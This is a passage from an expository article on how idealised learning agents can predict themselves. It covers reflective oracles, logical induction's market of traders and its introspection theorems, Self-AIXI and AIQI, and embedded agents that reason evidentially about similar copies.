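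Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because it adds random real numbers to the payoffs, while the new setting only allows payoffs that a program can calculate. All such payoffs fit into a list, and Foster and Young's random draw would almost never produce one of them, so both results are true. The restriction seems reasonable, since the list includes every payoff that someone can give a rule for calculating.

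Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can produce the exact ties that Foster and Young considered unlikely, such as the forecast of 51/101 in the snack example. The beliefs of a player who uses ζ depend partly on how the oracle completes programs that may never return an answer. The oracle can complete them so that the two actions have exactly equal value.

### What the solution costs

No computable player can have a reflective oracle, so the theorems describe players that nobody could build. A program can approximate the limit-computable oracles, but a player that stops the approximation after a fixed time is an ordinary computable player. In matching pennies, an opponent with enough time can run that player and choose the side it is less likely to have prepared for, as in Putnam's argument. If the approximation is better, the opponent needs more time, but such an opponent still exists.

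All the players must also use the same oracle. Suppose one driver's oracle makes drivers keep left and another's makes them keep right. Each driver's oracle describes the other driver incorrectly, so they may collide when they first meet. Each could later learn a simple habit of the other's, such as always keeping right, because that strategy is computable. But the theorems give no guarantee if the other's strategy is outside the class, as it may be when it depends on the answers of a different oracle.

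Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for players in general. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Nachbar had concluded that players can be guaranteed to learn to predict each other only if they partly agree before the game starts. A shared oracle is a very detailed agreement of this kind, because it settles which equilibrium players will reach if they know each other's programs. But they can still begin with very different beliefs about which strategies are likely.

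Finally, the theorems show that players will eventually make good predictions and near-best responses, but they give no way to calculate when. The bound on a player's extra loss doesn't determine when the loss will occur. An opponent could cooperate for a trillion rounds and then defect, and a player who had predicted every earlier round correctly might be almost certain that the opponent would cooperate again.

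## Can a learner hold accurate beliefs about its own future behaviour?

A program can learn accurate beliefs about the probabilities it assigns now and will assign later, with errors that shrink towards zero, but nobody can calculate in general how long this will take. An agent with a reflective oracle can also treat its own policy as one more unknown to learn about. Its hypothesis class then contains its self-predictions exactly, though no program can compute them.

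### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what a known program will output. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. A learner that has not finished its calculations needs other rules for assigning probabilities.

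Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a rule based on a market. For each sentence φ of a formal language there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The learner's probability for φ on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Two other things are needed:

- A deductive process publishes more theorems each day. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of up to n characters.
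- Traders look at the prices and decide how many shares to buy or sell. A trader is a program whose running time on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. The number of shares it trades must vary continuously with the prices, with no sudden jumps.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. These gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of truth values that the theorems published so far do not rule out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks a few dollars until the theorem appears, and from then on makes 50 cents a day.

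A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and shares in the two sentences sell for 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must together be worth at least $10, because at least one of the sentences is true and a share in a true sentence is worth $1.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader of this kind exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their other results from this condition.

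### Setting the prices

The traders react to today's prices, and today's prices have to allow for the traders' reactions. The algorithm deals with this circle as follows:

1. List the traders. No program can list exactly the programs that always halt, but a time limit removes the difficulty. The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial, and counts a program that misses its limit as making no trade.
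2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, and scale down any trade that could lose more than that. Do this for every b.
3. Combine the first n traders into one large trader, in which trader k with budget b has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
4. Search for prices at which the large trader's trades today could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The search succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose we raise the price of every sentence the large trader would buy and lower the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The trades vary continuously with the prices, so this adjustment does too, and the theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain anything. Some nearby fractions are almost as good, and a program can find them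 by trying every possibility.

The large trader can therefore never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large one could too, so no trader can exploit it.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor often recognises a pattern long before it could check each case. Suppose that a program takes vastly longer to run on each new input but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and that arithmetic can prove this for each input but not in general. The probability the inductor assigns on day n to the program outputting 0, 1 or 2 on input n still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying shares in these claims at low prices and waiting for the proofs. Program d, described earlier, never finished because it tried to predict itself by running itself, but an inductor can use a program's past outputs to predict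 it instead.

An inductor can have beliefs about its own prices, since arithmetic can describe them. Let φₙ be a sequence of sentences that a fast program can write down, such as "the n-th digit of π is a 7", and consider a second sentence, "the price of φₙ on day n is between 70 and 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues proved in their introspection theorem that the inductor's probability for the second sentence approaches 1 on days when the price is clearly inside that range and 0 on days when it is clearly outside. The theorem does not cover prices almost exactly at 70 or 80 cents, but the margin it leaves out around each endpoint can shrink towards zero as n grows.

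The inductor can learn accurate beliefs about its own prices because its traders can see today's prices. If φₙ costs 75 cents and a true sentence about that price is cheap, a trader can buy that sentence at a profit without running the market's program. The theorem concerns whole sequences, so for one sentence on one day, the inductor may not yet have learned how the sentence's price is connected to the sentence about that price.

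Gödel's method also produces sentences about their own prices. Let χₙ be a sentence that arithmetic proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Any price is then wrong, because a price below 80 cents makes χₙ true and a price of 80 cents or more makes it false.

| Price of χₙ on day n | Is χₙ true? | Who profits, per share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | Yes | The buyer, by 40 cents |
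| 79 cents | Yes | The buyer, by 21 cents |
| 80 cents | No | The seller, by 80 cents |
| 95 cents | No | The seller, by 95 cents |

The inductor's price for χₙ nevertheless approaches 80 cents. Suppose a trader buys a whole share when the price is 79 cents or less, a fraction that shrinks to zero as the price rises from 79 to 80 cents, and nothing above that. It waits for each purchase to be settled before making another. It buys only true sentences, so it would make unlimited profits if the price were 79 cents or less on infinitely many days. A similar trader can sell whenever the price is 81 cents or more. Neither trader can make unlimited profits against the inductor, so the price eventually stays between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for any narrower range around 80 cents, and for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 80 cents.

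A trader that bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at any other price would profit every day, whatever price the market set. The rules exclude this strategy because it switches abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents.

The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no permitted trader can reliably predict whether it will be above or below that. The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%. MIRI's announcement of its research, *New paper* (2016), describes the version with a threshold of 50%, where prices move back and forth across the threshold in a way that looks random to any polynomial-time method.

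Putnam's argument still applies. With a threshold of 50%, the truth values of χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, … form a sequence of the kind Putnam constructed, and the inductor loses at least one bit on each of them, as any computable predictor must against an opponent that runs it. The inductor learns that it can't do better than even odds here. The result was similar for the machine T, which was designed to contradict a reflective oracle, because the oracle had to answer at random. The inductor, however, is deterministic, and its prices look random only to traders with too little time to calculate them.

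### Trusting its later beliefs

The inductor also learns what to expect of its future prices. Its probability for φₙ on day n approaches the value it expects to assign on a later day, such as day 2n or day 2ⁿ. If it expected the price to rise from 30 cents to 60, traders would buy now to sell later, and their buying would push up the current price until the expected rise disappeared. The inductor can still expect its probability to change, as long as the possible rises and falls balance out on average.

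Another theorem is roughly that the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of at least 95%, conditional on its giving φₙ a probability above 95% on a given later day. This rough version is false for some sentences. One example is a φₙ equivalent to "my probability for φₙ on that later day will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φₙ is false, so the inductor learns to give φₙ a probability near 0 conditional on that. It can therefore disagree with its later self when it knows that its later self faces a paradox. The exact theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "above 95%" with one that takes effect gradually as the later probability rises above 95%.

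By Löb's theorem, a formal system that could infer the truth of every sentence from its provability would prove everything. The inductor's trust in itself is weaker, because it is probabilistic and its errors disappear only in the limit. Its beliefs about whether arithmetic is consistent are similarly limited. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, and for large n, the inductor is nearly certain by day n that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. But its probability that arithmetic is consistent approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, since arithmetic can neither prove nor refute its own consistency.

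### How long does it take?

The construction gives a guarantee that holds every day. The large trader never gains more than $1, and the weights imply that trader k with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. Suppose the trader that buys χₙ at 79 cents or less is number 10 on the list, with a budget of $1. It can never gain more than $6,144, so it can make fewer than 30,000 purchases.

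This resembles the bound on the total loss of Solomonoff's mixture, and it has the same weakness that it does not determine when the mistakes will happen. It is also far looser, because the weights fall with a trader's position on the list rather than with the length of its program. A trader with a program of only 100 bits might be around number 2¹⁰⁰, and its limit would then have about 4 × 10²⁹ digits.

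Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor over a theory that can describe programs can have a general deadline. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. To find out whether a sentence is provable, we could search for a proof while also checking the sentence's price after each deadline. If the sentence is provable, we eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its price approaches some limit below $1, so it eventually misses a deadline. We would then have a method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

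The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it runs more and more traders each day and finds its prices by brute force. "Logical Induction" presents it as a model of good reasoning, comparable to Solomonoff's predictor, and not as a practical tool. The algorithm cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. It also takes no actions, so its "future behaviour" consists entirely of the prices it will set.

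### Learning about oneself instead of planning

AIXI chooses an action by planning everything it might do afterwards, assuming it will always choose the best option. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions from its past behaviour instead. Like AIXI, it has a mixture ξ of possible environments, but it also has a mixture ζ of possible policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It updates ζ after each of its actions, as if it were watching someone else act.

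For a fixed number of steps, the value that Self-AIXI gives to a history h is

V(h) = Σ ζ(a | h) × Σ ξ(e | h, a) × (r + V(hae)),

where a, e and r stand for actions, percepts and rewards, as in AIXI's formula. That formula has a maximum over actions in place of the first sum. Self-AIXI takes the maximum only for the action it is about to choose, and uses ζ for all the later ones.

Suppose that in each round of a game, the agent can go left and collect 5 points, or go right and then open one of two boxes. It knows which box holds 10 points and which is empty, and it values only the current round's points. AIXI goes right and takes the 10 points. If ζ assigns only a 30% probability to opening the full box, Self-AIXI values going right at 3 points, so it goes left.

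The learner's self-model is wrong, because if it reached the boxes it would compare them and open the full one. But as long as it goes left, it never sees itself do this. It might still work out what it would do from similar choices elsewhere, since ζ can include policies such as "always take the larger reward". If ζ had started at 60%, the learner would have gone right, seen itself open the full box and become more confident.

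Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward, as judged by ξ, approaches AIXI's on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. Their proof makes two assumptions about the agent:

1. Its own policy is one of the policies in ζ.
2. It is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the reward it could expect to miss after an action it doesn't take is not much greater than what it could expect to miss after the action it does take.

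The box example shows what the second assumption excludes. After going left, the agent has nothing more to lose in that round, but after going right, its self-model would make it lose 7 of the 10 points. The authors conjecture that the assumption holds except in some exotic cases.

A computable approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three of five test environments and equally well in the other two. These results are encouraging for replacing planning with learning, but they can't show that the assumptions hold for the ideal agent.

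### Putting the agent in its own class

The first assumption again raises the problem of a predictor that lies outside its own class. If ζ covers all computable policies, ζ is not computable, and there is no reason to expect the policy of an agent that relies on it to be computable. Catt and colleagues point out that one can always add the mixture ξ to its own class of environments, and suggest doing something similar for policies.

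Adding ξ is harmless, since averaging a mixture with itself changes nothing. Adding the agent's policy is harder because it changes ζ, and the agent's choices depend on ζ, so the policy we added may no longer be the agent's. We need a fixed point, meaning a policy that is still the agent's after we add it.

Wyeth and colleagues identified this gap and filled it with the class of oracle-using strategies from their work on games. That class already contains a suitable ζ. The oracle also compares the agent's actions and breaks ties, as it does for players in a game. The resulting version of Self-AIXI sometimes randomises and belongs to the class that ζ covers.

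They prove this in two settings. In the first, ξ can be any mixture whose predictions a program can calculate to any accuracy. This restricts ξ, because no program can list all the environments of this kind, so ξ can't be a mixture of exactly those. In the second, the environments can also consult the oracle, so they can contain other agents like this one.

Sharing an oracle was hard to justify for separate players, but it is more natural here because a single agent can reasonably use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. Wyeth and colleagues expect the convergence results to hold even if the real environment does not use the oracle, as long as that environment is in the class.

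Wyeth and colleagues also corrected an equation in the original paper that averages the values of different policies using each policy's weight before the current action. The weights should be updated first, because the action is evidence about which policy the agent is following. Suppose ζ gives equal weight to "always bold" and "always cautious". An agent considering a bold action should predict that it will go on being bold, but under the original equation it would still give caution a probability of one half. Wyeth and colleagues think the equation was probably a slip, since it doesn't fit the rest of the paper.

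Their theorems do not remove the second assumption. They call it slightly unnatural and note that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove without this assumption that a version of Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random eventually performs almost as well as possible in its actual environment. The designer can make the remaining gap as small as desired, but not zero. In the example, such an agent would sometimes go right by chance, see itself open the full box, and correct its self-model.

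Kim and Lee developed the proof for a different agent, AIQI, which has neither a model of the environment nor a separate model of its own policy. It records how much reward followed each past action over a fixed number of steps and learns to predict that total directly. Self-reference is still a problem, because the reward that follows an action depends on what the agent does next, which depends on its predictions. The agent's class of predictors must therefore include the correct one for an agent that uses that class. A reflective oracle again provides such a class, as long as the agent may break ties at random.

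### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, but Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Each of their hypotheses is a whole universe that specifies both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent uses a single mixture of these universes to predict one sequence of alternating actions and percepts.

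In this framework, an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about the world and its percepts as evidence about itself. This matters most when the world contains similar agents, such as copies of one AI model, animals that share genes, or unrelated agents that have found the same solution to a problem. An agent that notices itself becoming more cautious can then expect similar agents to do the same.

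Suppose the agent is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). It thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player works the same way and so will make the same choice, and a 20% chance that the other player tosses a coin.

| The agent's action | If the other player does the same | If the other player tosses a coin | Expected payoff |
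|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Defect | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The agent cooperates, as it would whenever the chance of similarity was above 50%. An agent that treated its action as independent of the other player's would expect 1 point more from defecting, whatever it believed about the other player.

Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. The table follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, and the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential calculation is rational for an agent that is part of its world, because similarities between agents are facts that good predictions should reflect. A causal theorist can accept those predictions and still reply that the other player's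 choice will be the same whether or not this agent defects. The mathematics of self-prediction doesn't settle that dispute, but it does require that the agent isn't already certain of its choice, because an expectation conditional on an action with probability 0 is undefined.

The agents' beliefs about similarity can come from a preference for simple hypotheses. A description of a universe with two copies of a program needs to specify that program only once, so this universe gets more weight than any single, otherwise similar universe in which the second program is different but equally long. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a Solomonoff-style prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. The amount may be very small, though, because the second agent could be running any of a great many different programs, which together may outweigh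 the single case of a perfect copy.

These agents also need a grain of truth, which here means that their hypotheses include the true universe, with all of the agents in it. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with reflective oracles, using a hypothesis class that also includes every computable universe. The agents can consult the same oracle as the universes they consider, so a universe full of such agents is itself one of their hypotheses. Each agent can then predict the others while taking into account that they are predicting it, despite the regress this creates.

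The resulting play need not be a Nash equilibrium, which assumes that a player can change strategy while the others stay the same. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with everyone else's. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is best given the agents' actual similarities. Two exact copies that both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be in an embedded equilibrium, although each would gain by defecting if the other's choice stayed fixed. Unlike FairBots, the copies don't need to read each other's programs.

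The convergence theorem guarantees only the subjective kind, and only approximately. Two agents might cooperate forever because each believes that if it defected, the other would defect in the same round. If neither ever defects, neither finds out whether this is true. They correctly predict what actually happens but may be wrong about how similar they are.

### What each approach can promise

| | Logical induction | Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Embedded agents with a reflective oracle |
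|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts about itself | Its present and later probabilities | Its later actions | Its later actions, together with the rest of the world |
| Can a program carry it out? | Yes, extremely slowly | No, though a program can approach it in the limit with a suitable oracle | No, since it also needs a reflective oracle |
| Is the learner exactly in its own class? | No class of this kind: it has to outlast traders that are faster than it is | Yes | Yes |
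| What it achieves in the end | Errors about its own beliefs that shrink to zero | Nearly optimal reward, if it also explores | Accurate predictions and an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium |
| What holds at every finite time | A limit on each trader's total gains | A limit on the total extra loss of its predictions | A limit on the total extra loss of its predictions |

The entries in the last row limit the total error but not when errors occur. Practical questions about a particular machine are often narrower, such as whether it will finish a certain task before noon. An inductor may answer that well after a long record of similar tasks, but these theorems don't guarantee its accuracy on any one question on a given day.
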